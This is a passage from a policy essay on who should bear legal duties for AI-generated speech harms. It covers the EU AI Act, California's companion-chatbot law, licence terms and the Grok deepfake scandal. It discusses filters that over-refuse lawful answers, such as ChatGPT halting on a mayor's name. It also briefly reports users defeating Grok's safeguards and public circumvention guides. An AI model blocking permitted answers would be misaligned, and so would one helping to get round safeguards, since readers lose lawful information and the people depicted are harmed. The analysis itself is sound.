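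This gap weakens the claim that harm occurs only at the output. A removal duty takes effect after publication, when other people may already have saved the image. The European ban also leaves the method to the company, but it applies to the AI system that makes the image, so a regulator can act before anyone publishes one.

### The incentive to block too much

The main objection to regulating only results is that companies may choose the cheapest filter, even if it blocks lawful speech. Suppose a newspaper loses one cent in custom each time its AI system refuses to answer, and €10,000 in damages and legal fees each time the system makes a false accusation. The newspaper then saves money by refusing whenever the chance of a false accusation is greater than one in a million. Almost every answer refused near that threshold would have been lawful, but the newspaper bears very little of the loss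 to readers who wanted it.

The experience of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, illustrates the danger. In 2023 Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison over a bribery scheme that he had helped expose. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write his name, apparently because of a filter. This blocked the false story, but also any accurate account of what Hood had done. Google could similarly obey the Munich order by showing no overview for any search that names the publishers.

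Defenders of the approach reply that the law can restrain such filters by requiring platforms to explain each removal and reconsider it when the user objects. These duties give platforms some reason to avoid careless removals. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no appeal procedure for the person who posted an image, and it shields platforms from liability for removing lawful images in good faith. The Digital Services Act provides much stronger safeguards for users' posts.

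Those safeguards largely fail to protect a chatbot's readers. The duty to give reasons applies when a company restricts information that a user provided, so the creator of a blocked custom GPT could probably demand an explanation. The duty doesn't cover a reader whose question about the councillor goes unanswered, because the company hasn't restricted anything the reader provided. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't help that reader, since the right to appeal applies to platforms. OpenAI will have to consider freedom of expression in its yearly risk assessment, which may discourage the crudest filters but gives individual readers no remedy.

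A legislature could close part of this gap by requiring large chatbot operators to tell users when a filter has blocked a reply, name the rule behind the block, and review the decision on request. Software could write the notices cheaply, and people would need to review only disputed cases. A limit on refusals, like the one in China's standard, would help users who never complain. Neither measure would catch a chatbot that answers the question but leaves out a real conviction, because the user would not know anything was missing.

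## The case for binding deployers and users through terms and use rules

A model or filter usually has to evaluate a reply without information about how people will use it. The same paragraph about a bribery trial could appear in a news report, a novel or a smear. Rules about use put the duty on someone who knows more, either the business that deploys the model for a particular task or the person who publishes its output.

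### Who knows the context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which may only ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to, so developers can only stop the model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails at all.

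They first listed sexual images made without consent as an exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown consented. They still think refusing all nudity can be a worthwhile trade-off, though refusing all emails would not be. Child sexual abuse images remain an exception because they are harmful no matter how they are used.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the misuse happens, such as in email scanners. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Investigators can detect misuse more easily than the model can because they can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone. They still think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many safeguards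 belong elsewhere but objects to blanket statements that rule out safeguards in the model.

The argument from context is most convincing for narrow products. The newspaper knows that readers will ask its chatbot about local people, and it has an archive and reporters to check the answers. A company that offers a general chatbot to the public may have little more information about a user's purpose than the model has.

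The title of Perault (2025), *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, states a broader rule for legislators. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Perault argues that rules on development would burden start-ups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance, and would not change whether a fraudster is liable. Enforcing existing law instead might require technical training for prosecutors. Perault was writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, also from a16z, still puts punishing harmful uses first but calls for a national standard on model transparency, which is a duty on developers.

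The hammer comparison fits a fraudster's case but not the councillor's, because nobody misused the newspaper's chatbot. A reader asked an ordinary question and received a false answer. A use-based law covers this case only if "use" includes the newspaper's decision to offer the chatbot.

Curl and Rozenshtein do include such decisions. They would hold deployers responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures, and users for sophisticated misuse that deployers could not reasonably prevent. They note that agencies for medicine, employment and finance already supervise many of these businesses. Two American measures on emotional support show the difference between regulating use and regulating development. Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots. A Tennessee bill would make it a felony for developers to train a model to offer emotional support, whatever product the model ended up in.

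Use rules can also overlap or leave gaps. A health chatbot that answers insurance questions might face conflicting rules from two regulators, while a chatbot that fits no existing category might face no use rules at all.

### Holding only the human speaker responsible

Some civil-liberties advocates would go further and usually hold only the person who uses AI to break the law responsible, as the law does when someone libels a neighbour with a word processor. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, prominently defends this approach. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues that liability belongs to "the person who commits unlawful acts rather than the instrument". FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* adds that "it is ultimately a person that ends up deciding what to ask", and which answers to keep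 and share.

FIRE's *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for a story in which FIRE's president burns down its office, then spreads the story as if it were true. That user is as liable for defamation as if they had written the story unaided. FIRE objects to making OpenAI liable too, for supplying exactly what the user requested. It expects companies that fear such lawsuits to restrict everyone's speech.

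In that example, the person who spread the story knew it was false and chose to publish it. Punishing that person does not restrict other users, so a novelist could still ask for the same story. Existing law may also be enough. Coleman's (2026) testimony to Kentucky legislators, *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, recommended starting with the state's laws on fraud, defamation, consumer protection and civil rights, which apply whatever technology someone uses.

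But the approach has no obvious defendant when a chatbot invents an accusation by itself. The councillor could sue a reader who repeated the bribery story, but not one who only asked a question. FIRE leaves open the possibility that companies could be liable. Its answer to who is responsible for AI-generated expression begins "It depends", and it allows that creators, owners or users might be.

FIRE's constitutional argument also makes it harder to treat the user as the only speaker. FIRE bases protection for chatbots on the rights of both the developers who design them and the users who prompt them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) similarly argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, reward some answers over others and write system prompts. If those choices make a reply partly the developer's speech, the developer cannot easily claim to be as uninvolved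 as the maker of a word processor. Newspapers likewise have a right to publish but must pay damages when they commit libel.

The speaker-only approach would reject two of the four sample duties almost entirely. It would not require a chatbot to be politically neutral, and FIRE opposes compulsory labels on lawful AI-made expression because they force people to carry the government's message. The approach would still allow the law to punish someone who published a sexual image of a neighbour without consent.

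### How terms pass a duty down the chain

AI companies already regulate how their models are used through contracts and usage policies, which they can enforce by suspending accounts. When a business builds an app on an AI company's model, its contract may require it to impose the same rules on its own customers. For example, the rules could pass from the AI company to the app builder, then to a newspaper that uses the app, and then to the newspaper's readers through its terms.

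Developers of open-weight models cannot suspend a downloaded copy, so some put use restrictions in the licence. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) list prohibited uses, and Meta's licence for its Llama models incorporates an acceptable use policy. A company that redistributes the model should pass on the restrictions.

A contract generally gives rights only to the parties who made it. If the newspaper defames the councillor in breach of the AI company's terms, the company can end the newspaper's access, but the councillor usually cannot sue under those terms and has to rely on ordinary defamation law. The AI company also has little reason to suspend a profitable customer over a breach that attracts no attention.

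Even these promises may not be binding under contract law. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American copyright law protects model weights or outputs, so a company may own nothing it can license in the traditional way. A claim for breach of contract might also fail, because some American courts refuse to enforce terms that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect. And if a user posts a model's output online, people who find it there haven't agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons not to enforce many of these restrictions, which can discourage research and competition. They would have legislatures rather than companies define harmful uses.

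### Laws that give terms more force

A statute can require licences to include particular terms. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a covered company must build a hidden disclosure into content its system generates. If the company licenses the system to someone else, the contract must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to include that disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it does not depend on whether copyright protects the model's weights. But the 96 hours start only when the company learns of the change, which it may never do if the licensee runs the model privately.

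The Digital Services Act mainly limits how companies enforce their terms. Article 14 requires clear rules and proportionate enforcement, and companies must consider users' fundamental rights when they restrict what users provide. A service covered by the article could not fairly suspend someone for a political opinion under a rule against fraud. The article doesn't require a company to prohibit anything the law allows. Article 23 also requires online platforms to warn, and then temporarily suspend, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

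Consumer law applies to what a company promises. A rule that users must not create sexual images of real people is a demand on users, so the company doesn't deceive anyone merely because a user breaks it. If the company advertises that it monitors and enforces the rule but does neither, the US Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can be misleading if the commitment is firm and verifiable.

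### Suspensions and lawsuits

In November 2025 OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a toymaker whose talking teddy bear ran on GPT-4o. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that researchers at the Public Interest Research Group had found that the bear explained how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes. According to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said its rules against endangering or sexualising minors apply to every developer that builds on its models, and that "we monitor and enforce them".

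The suspension responded to a foreseeable failure by the business that had chosen to put a general model in a toy, and no court could have imposed a sanction so quickly. But it followed a consumer group's published tests, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works. OpenAI had also supplied the model that produced the replies, and its safeguards had not prevented them.

Lawsuits have been much rarer. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sought damages or an injunction for breach of its terms. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibited harassment and similar abuses, but nobody had sued the many people who used the model to make sexual images without consent. Public authorities had begun to act without relying on the licence. The San Francisco City Attorney, for example, sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images.

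In December 2024 Microsoft sued a network it accused of breaking into its AI service, altering it and reselling access. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) states that the network's instructions helped customers make intimate images of celebrities, which Microsoft's terms prohibit. Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, England, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and alleged that another ten people had used the tools to make images that breached the terms. Because Microsoft also accused the network of breaking into its service, the case is a weak test of whether terms alone are enforceable.

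xAI's 2026 lawsuit against a customer in South Carolina is a better test. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports the allegation that the man uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children over about ten weeks and asked Grok to sexualise them. xAI accuses him of engineering prompts to defeat its safeguards. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the case as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced.

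Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that xAI's complaint against a South Carolina customer opens with a post in which Elon Musk warned that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as people who upload it. This is close to the speaker-only position, and xAI has an obvious interest in it. Quartz (2026) reports that three teenagers in Tennessee have brought a class action against xAI over abuse images that someone allegedly made with a third-party app licensed to use xAI's technology. A British member of Parliament has also sued xAI over sexual deepfakes. If the allegations against the customer are true, he is plainly responsible, but a court could also hold xAI liable if it failed to take reasonable care.

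### What happens to restrictions in licences

Most popular open-weight models have no acceptable use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2 per cent had such a policy, while 61.4 per cent had a permissive open-source licence, which lets people use the model for almost anything.

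Some developers publish a usage policy but release their models under a licence that may override it. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, but neither the model pages nor the licences refer to it. Most of these models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which Chae and colleagues say grants rights too broad to allow such a policy. American courts are also reluctant to enforce terms that a company merely links to, unless the user had notice of them. Chae and colleagues want standard use policies and new licences that incorporate them.

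Where a model's licence does contain restrictions, they often disappear when someone builds an application with the model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into software projects on GitHub and found that only 0.4 per cent of the links from a model with an AI-specific licence led to a project with the same type of licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a later study by the same team, found 4.2 per cent in a different sample. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped its AI-specific licence.

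These figures count licence labels and don't measure misuse. A developer can put a permissive licence on its own code and still owe obligations under the model's licence, and it is possible that none of the 314 applications has been used for anything StarCoder's licence prohibits. The later study also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face. But people who use these applications would probably never learn that the restrictions exist, so a law that relied on licences to pass duties along would leave most of them unaware of their duties.

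### California's duty on companion chatbots

A legislature can avoid this problem by imposing the duty directly on whoever offers the service. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, does this for companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, and it probably does not cover the newspaper's chatbot.

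As enacted, the law requires an operator to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it is human. The operator must also maintain and publish a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, it must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual suggestions. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

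These duties suit an operator because most depend on features of the service. Ordinary software can count three hours and display a notice, whichever model generates the replies. Preventing harmful replies about suicide is harder because the operator may rely on another company's model, but the operator can add its own classifier or choose a different supplier. The extra protections for minors depend on what the operator knows about users' ages, so a company that doesn't ask may avoid some of them.

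FIRE opposes blanket warnings on chatbots because they cover many harmless conversations. SB 243 partly avoids this objection, since it requires a warning for adults only where someone could be misled. FIRE also argues more broadly that courts should not hold anyone liable for the psychological effects of speech that adults choose to engage with. In a private conversation with a companion chatbot, however, no human publishes anything, so a law aimed only at publishers would protect nobody. *The Listener's First Amendment* recounts a lawsuit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, in which the court let product-defect claims proceed, but the case settled in January 2026 without an appeal.

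### A small firm and a newspaper's comment desk

Suppose a four-person firm downloads an open-weight model, runs it on rented servers and sells the newspaper a tool for its comment desk. The tool summarises readers' discussions and drafts replies, which the newspaper posts under its own name.

The firm chooses the model and can fine-tune it. It writes the system prompt, connects the tool to the newspaper's archive, sets the filters and decides how long to keep records. The firm and the newspaper together decide whether a person must approve each draft. The firm holds its own copy of the model, so only the firm can change it, and the developer cannot switch it off.

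The firm cannot change what the model learned before release without training it further. It probably does not know what was in the training data, so it may not realise that the model tends to confuse witnesses with defendants. It cannot control other copies of the model or stop readers from copying a reply and removing its label. Its contract with the newspaper cannot take away the councillor's right to sue, though it can settle whether the firm or the newspaper eventually pays.

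The costs below are illustrative, assuming the tool drafts 200 replies a day, 40 of which name a person, and staff time costs €50 an hour.

| Duty | What the firm and newspaper could do | Rough cost | What would remain outside their control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sexual images of real people without consent | Leave image generation out of the tool | Almost nothing | Images that readers make elsewhere and try to post |
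| Liability for false statements about named people | Have an editor spend three minutes checking each draft that names someone | €36,500 a year, plus damages for any errors missed | The model's tendency to invent accusations |
| Political neutrality | Test matching questions about each party every month, with a person spending three minutes on each of 200 pairs | €6,000 a year, plus a little computing | Slant from the original training, and disagreement about what is neutral |
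| Label AI-made content | Add a visible label to every posted reply | €800 once, for two days' work | Copies that readers make without the label |

A visible label might not satisfy a law that also requires a machine-readable mark, and adding that mark would cost more if the model's developer supplied no tool for it. A comment desk loses almost nothing from the image ban only because it doesn't need pictures. A firm selling a photo editor would have to either establish consent or refuse many lawful requests.

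The defamation check takes the most time, at two hours a day, but it is still reasonable, since writing all 200 replies by hand at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. But if the newspaper's public chatbot gave 20,000 answers a day and the same share named someone, checking them would take 200 hours of staff time every day, and readers would have to wait for their answers.

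## The case for dividing the duty along the supply chain

The firm behind the comment-desk tool cannot fix the model's tendency to confuse witnesses with defendants, and the model's developer cannot check a draft reply against the newspaper's archive. Supporters of divided duties therefore want each company to take the precautions it can take most cheaply. Suppose that further training by the developer would prevent half of the tool's false accusations, and that a check against the archive would catch four-fifths of any that remained. Out of every 100 false accusations, the training alone would leave 50 and the check alone would leave 20, but together they would leave 10. A law that bound only one of the companies would lose part of that protection, even if it chose the company better placed to prevent the errors.

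### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

One principle of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, is that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend this principle as a starting point for AI, though they concede that people will disagree about who that party is. In their example, a user relies on plausible but false medical information from a chatbot. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, a platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it.

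They tentatively conclude that developers and deployers are probably best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, such as invented accusations, but that when someone misuses a system on purpose, it may make more sense to pursue that person. For material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images, they suggest joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover full damages from any one of the companies responsible.

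They also ask how much context someone needs to recognise the harm. Under their rule, upstream measures are blunter and so mainly suit harms recognisable without context, but they admit that few harms are truly context-free. Further downstream, a platform can forbid AI-made political advertisements without restricting other political speech. But someone has to monitor how people use the tool, and that work may fall on businesses with too little money or incentive to do it well.

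The cheapest arrangement can change as a market grows, so a statute that permanently places the duty on one party will sometimes place it on the wrong one. Suppose a fix would cost the developer €1 million and an equivalent check would cost each newspaper €2,000. If 100 newspapers use the model, the checks would cost €200,000 in total, so the newspapers should do them. Once more than 500 newspapers use it, the checks would cost more than the fix, so the developer should act.

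### Roles in the AI Act

The AI Act assigns its duties by role.

| Role | Main duties that affect speech | In the newspaper example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, publish a summary of its training data and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce systemic risks | The large AI company |
| Provider of a system | Tell people they are dealing with AI, mark AI-made content, and guard against banned sexual images | The newspaper, for its own chatbot |
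| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text, and not use a system to make banned images | The newspaper again |
| Company that modifies someone else's model | Take on a model provider's duties for the modification, if the change is large enough | The newspaper, only if its fine-tuning were enormous |

None of these duties covers a false statement about the councillor, which the Act leaves to national law.

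The Act also does little to make the companies help each other with such problems. Providers of general-purpose models must describe their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. The fuller duty, in Article 25, covers only high-risk systems. As the European Union amended it in 2026, if someone else turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified in advance that nobody may make that change. The newspaper's chatbot is not high-risk, but a similar rule would help the newspaper because it could learn about the confusion between witnesses and defendants before a reader did.

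### Labelling, split in two

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers most clearly in its rules on labelling. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial, as far as is technically feasible. Under Article 50(4), a deployer who uses a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the result is artificial.

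Suppose a party's campaign office makes a realistic video of the councillor accepting an envelope of cash. The video generator's provider can mark every file automatically without knowing who the councillor is. Only the office knows whether it will present the video as satire, pass it off as real or delete it, so the office has the duty to tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it breaks that duty, a journalist with the right software may still find the mark.

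The disclosure duty's exceptions depend on context, which is another reason to give the duty to the deployer. An obviously satirical or artistic work needs only a disclosure that does not spoil it. AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest needs a disclosure unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. So the newspaper probably would not have to disclose AI's role in a comment-desk reply that an editor had checked.

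This division leaves a gap when a private person makes the video for fun and posts it. That person is not a deployer under the AI Act, so the Act doesn't require anyone to add a visible label, though the file should still carry a machine-readable mark. If the video spreads on a very large platform, the Digital Services Act's rules on reducing systemic risks may lead the platform to label it.

The Act may also give the marking duty to the wrong company when the output is text. If a newspaper uses a model through the developer's interface, the duty falls on the newspaper as the system's provider. But marking text reliably usually means adjusting how the model selects words, which the newspaper generally cannot do. The developer could add the mark once for all its customers, so under the least-cost principle the developer should have to offer a mark.

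Article 50 has applied since August 2026, though the 2026 amendments gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking output. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine for failing to mark content is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A code of practice is meant to fill in the technical detail, and its first draft, from December 2025, had separate parts for providers and deployers. The amended Article 50 requires the Commission to assess whether following the code is enough to comply, and lets it impose common rules if not. According to the amending regulation's recitals, a company that follows the code is not legally presumed to have complied.

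### Grok's sexualised images, layer by layer

The Grok image scandal is a harder test of who could have prevented what. In late December 2025 Grok gained a feature for altering images and video. Users of X soon began asking it to undress people in photographs, which led to millions of sexualised images, mainly of women and girls, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

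A lawsuit reported in September 2026 accuses xAI of training its model on child sexual abuse material. Even if the allegation is true, it would not fully explain the scandal, because a model can learn to produce such material from lawful images alone.

Another complaint alleges that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". That phrase could refer to refusal training, prompt instructions or output filters, so it does not establish which layer failed. Vergnolle also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

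The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia go further and allege that the weakness was deliberate. They sued Elon Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, arguing that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that the suits also allege the companies built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity. Virginia claims the companies saw a chance to make more profit. The companies responded with a long public statement about protecting children.

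X's first public response relied on its rules for users. At the start of January 2026, its Safety account issued the same warning as Musk did to people who prompted Grok to make illegal content. On 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualised images of well-known women and of minors.

The companies then changed the service itself. They limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes a *Wired* investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's own website in June. Guides to getting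 around the restrictions were circulating publicly. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had estimated in its stock market listing documents that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million.

Authorities in several countries have acted, but their actions carry different weight as evidence.

| Authority | Action | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 | Official concern, acted on quickly |
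| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened an investigation into X in January 2026 | Suspicion of a breach |
| European Commission | Is investigating X under the Digital Services Act | No outcome as of 3 December 2026 |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Found in June 2026 that X Corp. and xAI had broken privacy law | A finding |
| Oregon and Virginia | Sued in November 2026 | Allegations for a court to decide |

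Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) notes that Ofcom can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The Canadian finding, which the newsletter techieray reports, is the firmest result in the table. It rests on privacy law, which applied without anyone having to decide which layer of Grok was at fault.

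On the undisputed facts, xAI was probably the least-cost avoider. It ran the model and could change the prompt, the filters and the feature. Users who asked for illegal images were more to blame than typical chatbot users, but suing them one at a time would have taken years. X could also have limited how far the images spread. But because the same business group controlled almost every layer, we can learn little from the case about how well unrelated companies would share a duty.

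### The reports that left Grok out

The case does reveal a weakness in dividing duties between laws. X has published three yearly risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that omitting Grok broke the law, because Grok was either part of X's service or a related system.

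The answer matters more since the 2026 amendments. When an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, the amending regulation's recitals make the platform's risk assessment the "first point of entry" for examining it. If the platform leaves the chatbot out, supervisors start from a document that does not discuss the danger. The AI Office, which supervises the largest AI companies for the Commission, can still investigate under the AI Act. But according to the same recitals, officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other.

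Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced its existing rules. A decision that platforms must include built-in chatbots when they address systemic risks would help with every kind of systemic risk, including those legislators have not yet thought to ban. But it would do nothing about small image generators that don't belong to a large platform.

### Whom the nudification ban binds

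The new ban does cover small generators. Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover generating or altering the material. Point (bb) applies the same prohibition to child sexual abuse material. Consent is no defence in that case, though national law may allow uses such as police work or safety testing. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

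A further paragraph, 1a, narrows the ban in different ways for different actors.

| Actor | What the ban forbids | Layer it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system intended to make the banned material | Offering the system at all | The whole system |
| Provider of another system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make it | Offering the system without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards | Any, at the provider's choice |
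| Deployer | Using any system for the purpose of making the material | Use |

A generator's provider also has to correct misuse that people report. Which measures are adequate depends on how much control the provider keeps. A company that runs its generator on a website could monitor for abuse, but someone who has released an open-source system cannot, and the recitals allow for this. A deployer who makes a banned image by accident does not break the rule, even if the system lacked proper safeguards. An app for making intimate images of consenting adults must have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

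Like the disclosure duty, the ban does not apply to private people acting at home. A developer who publishes only a model's weights may also fall outside it, because the ban covers systems, not models. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated decision-making, had asked legislators to allocate liability clearly and not to hold developers who take proper precautions liable for other people's jailbreaks. The final text largely does this for providers, since it requires only adequate safeguards.

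If the ban had been in force in January, it would have covered only some of the Grok images. Grok repeatedly undressed people on request, which made the result foreseeable and repeatable, so xAI would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate. But users also asked for pictures of women in bikinis, and the ban does not cover partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. The women in those pictures would have had to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy or harassment.

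It is too early to judge the ban's effect. One day after it began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the European Union, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

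### An older rule from internet law

Many of these websites are small and operate from outside Europe, so one option is to place duties on the companies they depend on. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend requiring app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50 members, including about one in six of the women, were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it.

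"Associated with" includes several different kinds of cases here. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudification app next to their biography or portrait. Many of the remaining results were old search listings, some for content that may never have existed. The eight cases and the gateway pages are serious enough on their own to justify action.

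*The Layers Principle* (2003), by Lawrence Solum and Minn Chung, sets out a well-known argument in internet law against binding companies so far from the problem. Engineers built the internet in layers, with cables at the bottom, then the protocols that address and carry data, then applications and content at the top. The lower layers carry data without needing to know what it means. Solum and Chung argued that the law should respect this separation and bind the layer where the problem lies or, if that is impossible, the nearest layer that will work. A rule aimed at a distant layer will block too much or too little, because the company there lacks the information to tell lawful content from unlawful.

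A 2002 Pennsylvania law let officials order internet access providers to block websites with child abuse images. Providers often did this by blocking numerical addresses that many unrelated sites shared. A federal court struck the law down in 2004, after evidence that efforts to block fewer than 400 sites had also blocked more than a million innocent ones.

Payment companies have been more effective but not more precise. In December 2020, after a newspaper exposed abuse videos on Pornhub, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on the site, and it removed millions of videos from unverified users. In July 2025, itch.io, a shop for independent games, hid all its adult titles from search while it reviewed them, because payment companies had objected to some sexual games. A payment company can threaten a website's whole income, so the website has reason to remove far more than anyone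 objected to.

The layers principle allows some of Shultz and colleagues' proposals. A domain registrar can only switch off a whole site, which would be excessive for a social network but suits a site whose sole purpose is to make fake nude images of people. An app store is closer to the problem, since it can read an app's description, test it and remove it without affecting others. The Commission is already pressing Apple, Google and Meta to explain what they are doing about such tools, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

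The principle transfers only partly to AI, because the layers of an AI system are much less separate than those of the internet. A cable carries a libel without affecting its wording, whereas training data and fine-tuning help determine what a model writes. Developers therefore have a weaker claim to be left alone than cable companies do. But the point about information applies well to AI. Article 50 fits it, because the provider marks files without judging them and the deployer, who knows the context, makes the disclosure. The nudification ban fits it less well, because the provider of a general image generator usually cannot check consent, so its safest course is to refuse all realistic nudes of identifiable people.

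### When each company blames the next

The most serious objection to shared duties is that they give every company someone else to blame. In the Grok dispute, for example, X blamed its users, and xAI sued one of them while facing lawsuits that, according to The Next Web, blamed the company instead.

An article in Fast Company Middle East points out that if a model's developer knows a downstream company must meet a safety standard, the developer may do less and leave the rest to its customer. The product could then be no safer overall, even though the regulated company is working harder. The article concludes that the law should focus on what each actor needs to contribute rather than on which single actor is best placed to prevent harm.

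Splitting the damages does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose a fix would cost the developer €6,000 a year and prevent €10,000 of harm to people like the councillor. If a court always divided the damages equally between the developer and the newspaper, the fix would save the developer only €5,000, so the developer would not make it. The newspaper would also save €5,000 and could offer to pay part of the cost, but a local newspaper has little chance of negotiating changes to a large company's model. The developer would have reason to act if the court made it pay the full loss whenever it had neglected a worthwhile precaution.

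Article 50 avoids the problem by giving each party a separate task. The provider must mark the video and the campaign office must disclose that it is fake, and neither is excused because the other complied. The nudification ban works similarly, since a user's bad intentions do not excuse a provider whose safeguards were inadequate. Separate tasks are much harder to assign for defamation, where one false sentence may have several causes and the councillor cannot see any of them.

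Under joint and several liability, the councillor would not have to work out each company's share. If the damages came to €10,000 and the developer was 70 per cent responsible, the councillor could collect the full sum from the newspaper, which could then claim €7,000 from the developer. The before-and-after tests that Hacker and Holweg propose would help determine those shares. But if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the newspaper would bear the whole loss. A small publisher facing that risk might reasonably stop its chatbot from discussing named people.

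## Whom the law can reach, and what free-expression law allows

If the newspaper pays the councillor in full, it can recover the developer's share only if a court can reach the developer. Enforcing any duty likewise requires finding the party it binds and making that party comply. This is much easier at some layers than at others. A few dozen companies pretrain large models, but hundreds of millions of people use them.

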